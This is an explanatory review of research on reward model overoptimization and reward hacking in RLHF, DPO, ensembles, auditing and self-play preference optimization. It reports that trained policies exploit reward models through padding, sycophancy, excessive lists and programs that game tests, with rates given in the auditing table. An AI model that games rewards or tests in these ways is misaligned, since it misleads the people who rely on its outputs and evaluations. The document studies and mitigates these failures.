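Light-tailed errors alone would not explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because error and quality were not independent. Answers that exploit a reward model may have features that make them worse, such as padding that displaces useful content. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

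Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can do harm if their spread varies with quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the reward model makes large random errors on answers whose true value is within one standard deviation of average and scores all others exactly. As selection becomes stricter, nearly all the top scores go to these middling answers, because large errors on them are more common than exceptionally good answers.

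### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy reward could never lower the true one. They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′),

where each reward is an average over the policy's behavior. Otherwise the pair is unhackable.

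In their example, a robot earns one point of true reward for each of three rooms it cleans. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the pair of rewards is unhackable as long as each policy always cleans the same rooms. A policy with a higher proxy reward cleans at least one more of the counted rooms and at worst skips the kitchen, so its true reward cannot be lower. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms.

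Once the robot can choose its actions at random, even the two-room proxy fails. Cleaning only the attic every time earns 1 point on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time earns 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. If the set includes all policies that can choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A language model is such a policy, so a proxy can rank every answer correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three answers are truly worth 0, 1 and 4, and a proxy gives them 0, 3 and 4. A policy that gives the worst and best answers equally often averages 2 on both scales. Switching to a policy that always gives the middle answer raises the proxy reward to 3 but lowers the true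 value to 1. To rule out every such case, the proxy must equal the true reward up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

The theorem also applies when the policies are limited to those that are nearly optimal under the proxy. For any finite set of policies that differ in their behavior, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, but training adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously rather than choosing from a finite set.

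This standard is very strict because it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never move between the two policies. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and note that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. A milder definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. It calls such a proxy hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The three-answer proxy is not hackable under this definition, since the answer it scores highest is also the best one. But the definition also does not cover cases where the true reward peaks and then falls almost back to its starting level. A developer would still want to avoid that decline, and the theorem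 implies that this requires limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimization.

### Overoptimization in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it has the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO, whose loss targets a fixed gap between the implied scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and with SLiC, whose loss stops widening the gap once it is large enough. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries against those in the dataset.

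Win rates rose and then fell with KL for all three methods. With weaker penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest of a single pass. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, so the results do not favor either form of the curve.

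Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the DPO loss not determining how much probability goes to answers outside the data. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, which the reference policy gives equally often, and the data contain one vote for y₁ over y₂ and one for y₂ over y₁. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives y₁ and y₂ equally often. The policy could give each half the time, or it could give each 0.5% of the time and y₃, which no labeler saw, the other 99%. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can shift probability to answers that nobody has judged.

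The problem did not show up in the usual training measures. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor how often the implied scores picked the preferred answer predicted summary quality well.

### Newer, larger and generative reward models

Models can differ in how far they can safely move from their reference policy, so one KL limit may not suit them all. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found such a difference with a training method that does not use a reference policy. Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters reached KL divergences at which the 2.8-billion-parameter model was already severely overoptimized.

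Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connected the useful amount of optimization to the amount of preference data. They model the true values of answers as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average improvement can't exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest. The best of N normal variables is about σ√(2 log N) above average, so even perfect knowledge of those answers would help only this much. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm if p is close to 1, and raises the ceiling by about 40%.

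To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 comparisons and used them to train proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then applied best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score grew almost exactly as √log M. A plain logarithm fit nearly as well, and for the smallest proxy the two fits were indistinguishable on the data.

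The theory suggests letting K grow in proportion to log(pM), since further optimization brings little gain. It does not predict how steeply quality falls afterward. The proxy in its proofs is the best possible estimate given the data, and maximizing it makes the true value level off but not decline. Real reward models, however, can be confidently wrong about answers unlike those in the data.

Generative reward models also have this problem. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare stories. Some gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. The labels came from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge trained on Reddit votes. They trained policies on the smaller judges' verdicts using an online version of DPO, which keeps collecting verdicts on the current policy's answers.

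The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than the verdict-only judges did, but they usually trained worse policies. The verdict-only judge led to a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Policies trained with the reasoning judges also lost more than twice as much of their rating between the peak and the end of training. One reasoning judge trained a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

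Larger judges generally helped, even when they were bigger than the policy. But with a reasoning judge of fixed size, larger policies peaked earlier. An 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 of about 460, a 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and smaller ones near the end. Gao and colleagues found no such effect, but they used a different kind of reward model and measured optimization by KL rather than training steps.

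The experiment doesn't establish that reasoning itself is harmful, because Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge with different methods. The gold judge was also a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may have favored policies trained by similar judges. When a different, larger model compared the best stories, those from policies trained by verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to show a difference. In one setting, 94% of the stories that the gold judge rated highly began with the same line.

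## How far do repairs that keep the single score work?

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a single score could represent the preferences exactly, so all the damage came from errors in the learned reward models. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. This is strong evidence that the fault lies in how developers estimate the score, not in using a single score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that a set of comparisons only loosely determines the score. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models on the same data, changing only the random seeds. The models' accuracy on new comparisons from the same dataset varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, they usually ranked different ones highest. The preferences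 behind the data were the same for every model, so the disagreement came from estimating the score.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that if the Bradley-Terry model holds, a different penalty protects much better against overoptimization with the same preference data. In that case, the problem is partly that training methods use the data poorly, not just that the data contain too little information. They also proved that no method can offer the same guarantee for preferences in general, which may contain cycles. A developer who abandons the single score therefore loses some protection against gaps in the data.

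Wang and colleagues take the opposite view, that compressing human aims into a simple score is itself a cause of reward hacking. If they are right, estimating that score more accurately should still leave some exploits.

### Ensembles

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust the answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining their scores:

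- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

Suppose five reward models give a strange answer the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and each gives an ordinary answer 1.5. The strange answer has the higher mean, 2 to 1.5, only because one model gave it a 6. The ordinary answer ranks higher if we use the lowest score, 1.5 to 1. It also ranks higher under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, because the strange answer's variance of 4 lowers its score to 0, while the ordinary answer stays at 1.5.

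Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles of five reward models raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with the noisy labels. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance among its scores prevented any decline in the gold score, but averaging the scores did not when the labels were noisy. In PPO training, the ensembles also needed a small KL penalty to prevent the decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced quality.

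Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and got less encouraging results. They used a reward model or an ensemble to pick the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare it with a summary from the original policy. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Separate pretraining makes the members' errors more varied, but it is expensive.

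Reinforcement learning still produced exploits that the ensemble rewarded. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which makes mistakes easier to avoid.

An ensemble cannot detect a mistake that all its members make. We can think of each score as the true value plus an error common to all the models and an error specific to one. If the specific errors are independent, averaging five scores cuts their variance to a fifth, but it leaves the common error unchanged. The variance penalty doesn't help either, because the common error doesn't make the models disagree. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows,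 the policy trained on its mean score converges to the right one if the reward models are unbiased, but to the policy that fits the biased score if they share a bias.

### A stronger penalty for rare answers

The KL penalty is small for policies that only occasionally give extremely rare answers, which is why it can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Huang and colleagues use a penalty that depends on the coverage coefficient,

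C(π) = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where the average is over the policy's own answers. The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy, and the chi-squared divergence is C − 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much more slowly as an answer becomes more common than it was before training.

The earlier policy gives certain overrated answers one time in a thousand, although the reference policy gives them once in 100 million. Its KL divergence is only 0.01, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100. Another policy, which gives only the better half of the reference policy's answers, each twice as often, has a KL divergence of 0.69 and a chi-squared divergence of 1. The KL penalty is therefore about 66 times larger for the harmless policy, while the chi-squared penalty is about 100 times larger for the one that exploits rare errors.

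The coverage coefficient also limits how wrong the reward model can be about a policy's answers. If m is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

average error on the new policy's answers ≤ √(C(π) · m).

More comparisons reduce m, and the penalty keeps C small.

Their method, χPO, changes one term in the DPO loss. DPO's implied score for an answer y is β log z, where z is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), and χPO uses β(z + log z) instead. Suppose the reference policy gives one answer once in a million, and the reward model overrates it by two points relative to all the others, which are tied. With β = 0.1, the exact solution with the KL penalty gives this answer 99.8% of the time, while the χPO solution gives it about 18 times in a million. However, χPO would also keep an equally rare answer rare if it really were two points better.

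Huang and colleagues' main result is a proof that, with enough comparisons, χPO does nearly as well as any policy with a small coverage coefficient. This includes the reference policy, so training can't make the model much worse. The number of comparisons χPO needs depends on the coverage of the policy it has to match, while for ordinary RLHF and DPO it can depend on the worst-covered policy that training might produce. Adding a term to DPO that encourages the policy to imitate the original answers does not fix this in general. Huang and colleagues also compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries.

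This penalty is weaker against exploits that involve common answers, as many do. In the earlier example, a KL penalty with β = 0.05 let the share of bulleted lists rise from 20% to 93%. With the same β, χPO would still raise it to 57%. The theorem also assumes that the reward behind the raters' choices is the true one, so flattery that raters approve of counts as quality.

### Removing spurious features

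Developers can correct a reward model for a bias they know about, such as length. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, tried to remove spurious features without naming them in advance. In their reward model, a language model reads the prompt and answer and estimates the strength θ of each of many factors. The score is

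r(y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …,

where the weights Φ are the same for all answers. Neither strengths nor weights can be negative, so factors can't cancel one another out. Training fits the scores to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry model, but it also includes a small penalty that pushes most strengths and weights toward zero. The score then depends on only a few factors, and factors that predict choices unreliably should lose their weight. The penalty contains no information about what people value, however, so a spurious feature could survive if it predicts their choices well.

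Duan and colleagues tested this on the hardest pairs in the benchmark RM-Bench, where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 for an ordinary reward model to 0.12 for theirs. Accuracy improved much less, from 57.3% to 60.4% over the whole benchmark, which implies a rise from 33.6% to about 36% on these pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so the new reward model still usually scored the worse answer higher.

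They also trained two Llama policies with 8 billion parameters against a larger version of the reward model. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points on eight benchmarks, but averaging their individual benchmark scores gives gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the 7.5 points come from a 39-point jump on one trivia test. These benchmarks mainly measure knowledge and problem-solving, so even the larger gains would be weak evidence about reward hacking.

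Two experts then compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. On average, they preferred the trained policy's answer in 51% of pairs and the original policy's in 31%. The comparison did not include a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, so it doesn't show that Duan and colleagues' reward model caused the improvement.

### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

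Developers can keep the reward model up to date with iterated RLHF, in which they collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, train a new reward model and continue training the policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter policy in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, they labeled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts using the same gold model as Coste and colleagues.

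Overoptimization generally decreased from round to round. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. In most versions of the method, the gains shrank after three rounds, and in all of them a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts diminishing returns from fresh labels.

Restarting the policy from its original state in each round was most reliable, but it limited how far training could go. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. OpenAI had a similar problem with goblins, which persisted after it removed the faulty reward.

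R2M, the method Huang and colleagues present in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, updates the reward model without new human comparisons, which are expensive. The reward model receives the policy's internal activations along with the text of each answer. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one, treating the first as preferred and the second as rejected. It then trains a small part of the reward model on these pairs, with an extra term that widens the gaps between scores.

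Compared with the same reinforcement learning method using a fixed reward model, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, by 5.2 points for one policy and 8 points for another. On Reddit summaries, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on a separate test set also rose, from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%.

These gains are surprising because the new training pairs contain no new judgments of quality. If the highest-scoring answer is an exploit, the update trains the reward model to score it even higher relative to other answers. Some length bias also remained. Reinforcement learning made one policy's answers 31% longer with the updated reward model, compared with 43% with the fixed one.

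### Discounting unreliable rewards

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and give less weight to rewards that are likely to be wrong. Many training methods sample several answers to a prompt and compute each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more common and answers with a negative advantage rarer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) estimates how easily an error in the reward could reverse the advantage's sign.

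The last layer of a reward model multiplies an answer's features h by weights w, so the advantage is

A = w · (h − h̄),

where h̄ is the group's average features. Changing the weights by a vector of length d changes the advantage by at most d · ‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that can reverse its sign is therefore

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is an assumed margin of error in the weights. Suppose two answers each have an advantage of 0.5, but one's features are at a distance of 2 from the average and the other's are at a distance of 10. Dividing the advantage by the distance gives a Δ of 0.25 for the first answer and 0.05 for the second. With ε = 0.04, the more typical answer keeps 84% of its advantage and the unusual one keeps 20%. If ε is larger than Δ, the advantage changes sign.

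Ono and colleagues measured how often a gold model preferred the policy's answers to reference answers. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy won 21% of the time after ordinary training and 60% with the new method. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy did not benefit, winning 67% of the time after ordinary training and 66% with the new method. On general instructions, ordinary training reduced the Qwen policy's win rate from 38% to 27%, while the new method raised it to 49%. An ensemble of three smaller reward models reached 6% with the Pythia policy, so the gains that Coste and colleagues found do not carry over to every setup.

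The new method did not prevent quality from collapsing when the KL penalty was very small. It also cannot correct a reward model that is wrong by a wide margin, because Δ is then large. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method using the gold model's evaluations, which a developer training on human preferences would not have.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a separate detector. A language model they call the Hacker learns to get high rewards from a fixed reward model without being caught. A small classifier, the Auditor, learns to distinguish its exploits from good answers by the reward model's internal activations. The Auditor then assigns each answer in ordinary training a probability q of being genuine, and the policy receives the reward

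R · q^γ,

where γ sets how severe the discount is. The formula needs positive rewards, because shrinking a negative one would raise it.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Before RLHF | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Ensemble | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 219 | 157 |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 40.6% | 18.4% |

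Auditing reduced helpfulness only slightly, to 78.6 from 79.2 after PPO, and the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. But the policy still gamed the tests nearly five times as often as before RLHF.

The Auditor is also less effective against kinds of exploits it was not trained on. When Beigi and colleagues trained it on sycophancy alone, the rate of gamed programs fell only from 61.3% to 48.2%. They acknowledge that the method may not fix problems in the preference data.

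One of their tests bears on the dispute over single scores. Among answers with high rewards, genuine ones averaged 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so the reward barely distinguished them. The Auditor gave the genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. The reward model's activations therefore contained information about quality that its output had lost, as Wang and colleagues would expect. But the discounted reward is also a single number and separates the two groups well, so the reward model could have computed a better single score from the information it had.

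### Who judged the improvements?

Of these repairs, only Duan and colleagues' reward model has results from human evaluators, and those cover 50 pairs of answers. Coste and colleagues relied on a gold reward model, as did Wolf and colleagues, while Ono and colleagues used either another reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano. The chat results for R2M come from AI judges. Beigi and colleagues also used AI judges, but they counted tokens and ran hidden tests on the programs as well, and neither of those measures depends on anyone's preferences.

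The choice of judge can change how much reward hacking an evaluation finds. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on them. They found more reward hacking with PaLM 2. A judge trained on the same data can share the errors that the policy has learned to exploit.

Experiments with a gold reward model also leave out raters' mistakes and cyclic preferences by design, so they measure how well a repair works when estimating the score is the only difficulty.

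## What is a minimax winner, and how does self-play find one?

The repairs described so far either estimate a score more accurately or limit the harm when it is wrong. None of them can represent a cycle like the earlier one, in which A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 90%. Swamy and colleagues instead look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They call it a minimax winner and prove that a policy can approach it by competing against its own answers.

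### A game between two policies

Their method starts from a preference function, which takes two answers and returns a number between −1 and 1. The number is the margin by which the first answer beats the second:

M(y, y′) = 2 · P(y beats y′) − 1.

A win rate of 60% becomes a margin of 0.2, an even contest becomes 0, and a certain win becomes 1. The margins could come from people, from a language model acting as a judge, or from a preference model trained on human comparisons. The function only has to be antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the two answers reverses the sign:

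M(y′, y) = −M(y, y′).

Every answer therefore has a margin of 0 against itself. Bradley-Terry preferences also satisfy this condition, so a preference function can represent cycles as well as everything that a score can represent.

For two policies π and π′, M(π, π′) is the average margin when each gives one answer to the same prompt. We can treat this as a game in which one player chooses π and receives M(π, π′), while the other chooses π′ and receives the negative of that amount. Game theorists call such a game zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss. A minimax winner is a policy whose worst result is as good as possible. It maximizes, over π,

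min over π′ of M(π, π′).

John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a minimax winner exists and that neither player loses anything by committing to a strategy first. Both players have the same options and antisymmetric payoffs, so neither has an advantage. A minimax winner's worst expected payoff is therefore exactly 0, which means it wins at least half the time on average against every policy. We can check this for a given policy by testing it only against single answers, because its expected payoff against any policy is an average of its payoffs against those answers.

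In the example, let a, b and c be the probabilities with which a policy gives A, B and C. The margins of the three possible challengers are then

- A: 0.2b − 0.8c
- B: 0.4c − 0.2a
- C: 0.8a − 0.4b

All three are zero when b = 4c and a = 2c. The minimax winner therefore gives A, B and C with probabilities 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7. Challenger C, for example, wins 90% of the time against A, 30% against B and 50% against itself, which averages

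2/7 · 0.9 + 4/7 · 0.3 + 1/7 · 0.5 = 0.5.

The same calculation gives 50% each for A and B. In Swamy and colleagues' general rule for three-way cycles, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B, which beats C, gets the largest share because C beats A by the largest margin. C gets the smallest share, although a Bradley-Terry model fitted to data with equal numbers of each pair scores it highest.

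This guarantee holds on average over the policy's random choices. When the minimax winner gives C, people would still choose B over C 70% of the time.

The guarantee also concerns only the minimax winner's win rate against its toughest opponent. In the earlier example of X, Y and Z, the minimax winner always gives X because nothing beats it, even though Y has a higher average win rate.

Swamy and colleagues add that if a reward explains the preferences, the minimax winner is the policy that maximizes that reward. This holds when the policy can give any answer, because the highest-scoring answer beats all the others. It can fail when training restricts the choice of policies, as in the example from Munos and colleagues where a policy with a lower average reward won slightly more than half the time.

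### Lotteries and duels

The idea comes from voting theory, where the options are candidates and the margins come from voters. Swamy and colleagues trace it to a 1965 paper by Germain Kreweras and to Peter Fishburn, who proposed it as a voting rule in 1984. Voting theorists call the winning mixture a maximal lottery because the rule elects a candidate at random, using the mixture's probabilities.

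*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that, given some mild technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two requirements. First, if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, they should also choose it when they vote together. Second, adding near-copies of one candidate should not change the other candidates' chances, and the copies should divide their share in the same proportions as if they were the only candidates. No rule that avoids lotteries meets both requirements.

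Both requirements matter for language models because developers often merge preference datasets from different groups of people, and a model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose C has two equally good wordings. C's average win rate against the other answers falls from 60% to 57%, because each wording is now also compared with the other, while B's rises from 55% to 60%. B now has the highest Borda score, although nobody's preferences have changed. The minimax winner still assigns probabilities of 2/7 to A and 4/7 to B, and divides the remaining 1/7 between the two wordings of C.

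Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, brought the idea into machine learning under the name "von Neumann winner". They studied systems that learn from duels, such as a search engine that mixes the results of two ranking methods and records which results users click. In one of their five-option examples, the fourth option beats three of its four rivals and has the highest average win rate. The von Neumann winner still gives it zero probability, because an equal mixture of the first three options beats it just under 52% of the time.

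Such disagreements between the rules were rare when Dudík and colleagues sampled more than a million sets of search rankers using simulated clicks. In over 99.9% of the sets, the von Neumann winner included at least one ranker that beat the most others.

How much a minimax winner randomizes depends on the preferences. If there is a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other, the minimax winner always gives that answer, however narrow the majorities. Brandl and colleagues cite strong evidence that most real elections have a Condorcet winner. They also cite simulations with 15 voters in which the share of elections with a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three candidates to 59% with 50. In the search data, most von Neumann winners used one or three options and none used more than five. A prompt has far more possible answers than these studies had options, so we can't infer from them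 how varied a language model's minimax winner would be.

Wang and colleagues, in their comparison of RLHF with standard reinforcement learning, extended the goal of finding a minimax winner to agents that take many actions in a row. Like Dudík and colleagues, they used two competing learners. Swamy and colleagues built on this work but used only one learner.

### Why one player is enough

We can solve a game with three answers by hand, but a real prompt has far too many possible answers for that. The usual approach is to let algorithms play the game repeatedly and improve. We measure their progress by regret, written Reg(T), which is how much more the best fixed policy would have earned over T rounds than the algorithm did. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret, Reg(T)/T, goes to zero as T grows, whatever its opponent does.

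Hedge is a standard algorithm of this kind. It starts with equal probabilities for all options. After each round, it makes options that would have done well more likely by multiplying each option's probability by exp(η · payoff) and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. Here, the payoff is what that option would have earned in the round, and η sets the step size.

If two no-regret algorithms play a zero-sum game against each other, their average strategies approach a solution. Dudík and colleagues used this method, known as sparring, and gave one learner the result of each duel and the other its negative. With language models, a developer would have to keep two large models in memory and train each against an opponent that keeps changing. Swamy and colleagues note that such adversarial training is notoriously unstable.

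Antisymmetry makes the second learner unnecessary. Suppose that in round t the first learner plays the policy pₜ and the second plays qₜ. Any policy π would have earned the first learner M(π, qₜ) and the second −M(pₜ, π), which by antisymmetry equals M(π, pₜ). If both learners use the same algorithm and start with the same policy, these payoffs are identical in the first round, so both learners make the same update. Their policies therefore match in every later round too, and the developer can leave out the second learner and let the first play against itself.

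This also gives a simple bound on the error. A policy that plays itself always earns M(pₜ, pₜ) = 0, so its regret is just what the best fixed challenger would have earned against it:

Reg(T) = max over π of [M(π, p₁) + … + M(π, p_T)] = T · max over π of M(π, p̄).

Here p̄ is the average policy, which picks one of the T policies at random and uses its answer. Dividing by T shows that no challenger can beat p̄ by more than Reg(T)/T. Swamy and colleagues state the bound as 2Reg(T)/T because they add the errors of the two identical players.

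With three answers, the paper's regret bound for Hedge over T rounds is 4√(T log 3). After 10,000 rounds, any challenger's margin is therefore at most about 0.042, so no challenger can win more than about 52% of the time.

The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of possible answers, but even that is large for long texts. If an answer has 500 tokens and each can be any of 100,000, the logarithm is about 5,800, compared with 1.1 for three answers. The same guarantee would then take more than 50 million rounds, and the algorithm would need every possible answer's win rate in every round. The theorem therefore shows that self-play gets close to a minimax winner given enough rounds, but not that a realistic amount of training is enough.

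Swamy and colleagues also proved that self-play's error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T, when the best policy beats every other by a larger margin than the others beat one another. X, Y and Z do not satisfy this condition, because X beats its rivals by only 0.1 while Y beats Z by 0.9. The condition will often fail for real prompts too, because they have many terrible answers that lose to almost anything.

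The main theorem applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, but the latest policy may be far from a minimax winner. In the A, B, C example, a policy that starts with equal probabilities first shifts toward C, which does best against it. As C becomes common, B does better, then A, then C again. The policy can keep cycling while its average approaches 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7. Swamy and colleagues note that other no-regret algorithms, such as optimistic mirror descent, make the latest policy converge too.

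### A reward that changes with the policy

To use self-play in practice, a developer can keep an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and change only the reward. Swamy and colleagues call their method Self-Play Preference Optimization, or SPO. For a model that answers prompts, it repeats four steps:

1. Sample several answers to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Compare every pair of answers with the preference function.
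3. Give each answer a reward equal to its average margin against the others.
4. Update the policy with PPO or a similar algorithm.

In place of a fixed score r(y), the policy is trained on

rₜ(y) = average of M(y, y′) over answers y′ from the current policy.

This is a win rate on a different scale, still a single number for each answer. Swamy and colleagues describe it as a policy-dependent reward model. The table shows how each answer's win rate changes with the policy it is compared against.

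| Current policy | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 40% | 90% |
| Always B | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Always C | 10% | 70% | 50% |
| All three equally often | 40% | 53% | 57% |
| Minimax winner | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Training on a fixed score would use the same row of this table indefinitely, whereas self-play changes rows as the policy changes. Once the policy is a minimax winner, all three rewards are equal, so they no longer favor any change to it.

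Self-play needs more judgments per prompt than a reward model does. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so the preference function makes 28 comparisons, while a reward model would give eight scores. When there are no prompts, as in most robot simulations, SPO can save effort by keeping a queue of recent attempts and comparing each new one with those. The queues in the experiments held between 10 and 1,000 attempts. SPO then divides an attempt's reward equally among its steps, which makes learning faster without changing which policies are best, because the total reward is the same.

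The algorithm in the theorem returns the average of all the policies from training, but the practical algorithm returns whichever one does best on validation data. This makes little difference when one answer is clearly best, but if preferences form a cycle, a single policy from training may favor one answer, and another policy could then beat it easily.

Swamy and colleagues list another advantage over DPO, which comes from sampling new answers rather than from the game. Suppose the data contain a single preference, for "The moon orbits around the earth" over "The moon orbits around the sun". Suppose also that the policy usually begins with "The moon" but occasionally with "The earth". One version of the policy always ends the sentence with "earth". Another ends it with "earth" after "The moon" and with "sun" after "The earth". Both give the same probabilities to the two sentences in the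 data, so they have the same DPO loss, even though the first sometimes writes that the earth orbits around the earth. A method that samples from the current policy would produce that sentence and could penalize it. Swamy and colleagues say that ordinary RLHF with PPO has this advantage too.

### Can a fixed score lead to the same policy?

Swamy and colleagues prove that for some preferences and some reference policy, neither RLHF nor DPO produces the minimax winner (Theorem 2.4). The reason is easy to see without a KL penalty. If one answer has the highest score, the best policy always gives that answer. If several answers tie for it, any mixture of them earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine the right proportions.

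A KL penalty makes the policy mix answers even when their scores differ, but this doesn't solve the problem. The paper's example uses three answers, here called d, e and f. Answer d beats e 70% of the time, e always beats f, and f always beats d. The minimax winner gives d and e with probability 5/12 each and f with probability 1/6. The reference policy gives all three equally often.

Their proof assigns a score of 1 to e and 0 to the others, so the trained policy gives d and f equally often for any β, but the minimax winner does not. A Bradley-Terry model would learn different scores, about −0.42 for d, 0 for f and 0.42 for e if all pairs are equally common. The conclusion still holds because a policy trained on these scores gives e more often than d for any β, while the minimax winner gives them equally often.

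DPO also fails on this example, because the minimax winner doesn't minimize the DPO loss. The minimax winner gives both d and e 2.5 times as often as f, so DPO's implied scores would place both above f. That is right for e but wrong for d, which always loses to f. The wrong prediction adds more to the loss than the right one removes, so a policy that gives all three answers equally often has a lower loss than the minimax winner for any β.

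How much the penalty helps with A, B and C depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy gives them equally often, the trained policy gives C most often and A least often for every β, whereas the minimax winner gives C least often. With β = 0.1, the trained policy loses to B about 66% of the time. The best β is about 2.8, at which no answer beats the policy more than about 54% of the time. That is a fairly small loss, but the penalty achieves this mainly by keeping the policy close to a reference that already mixes all three answers. If the reference policy gave C nearly every time, a strong penalty would make the trained policy do the same, and it would lose to B about 70% of the time.

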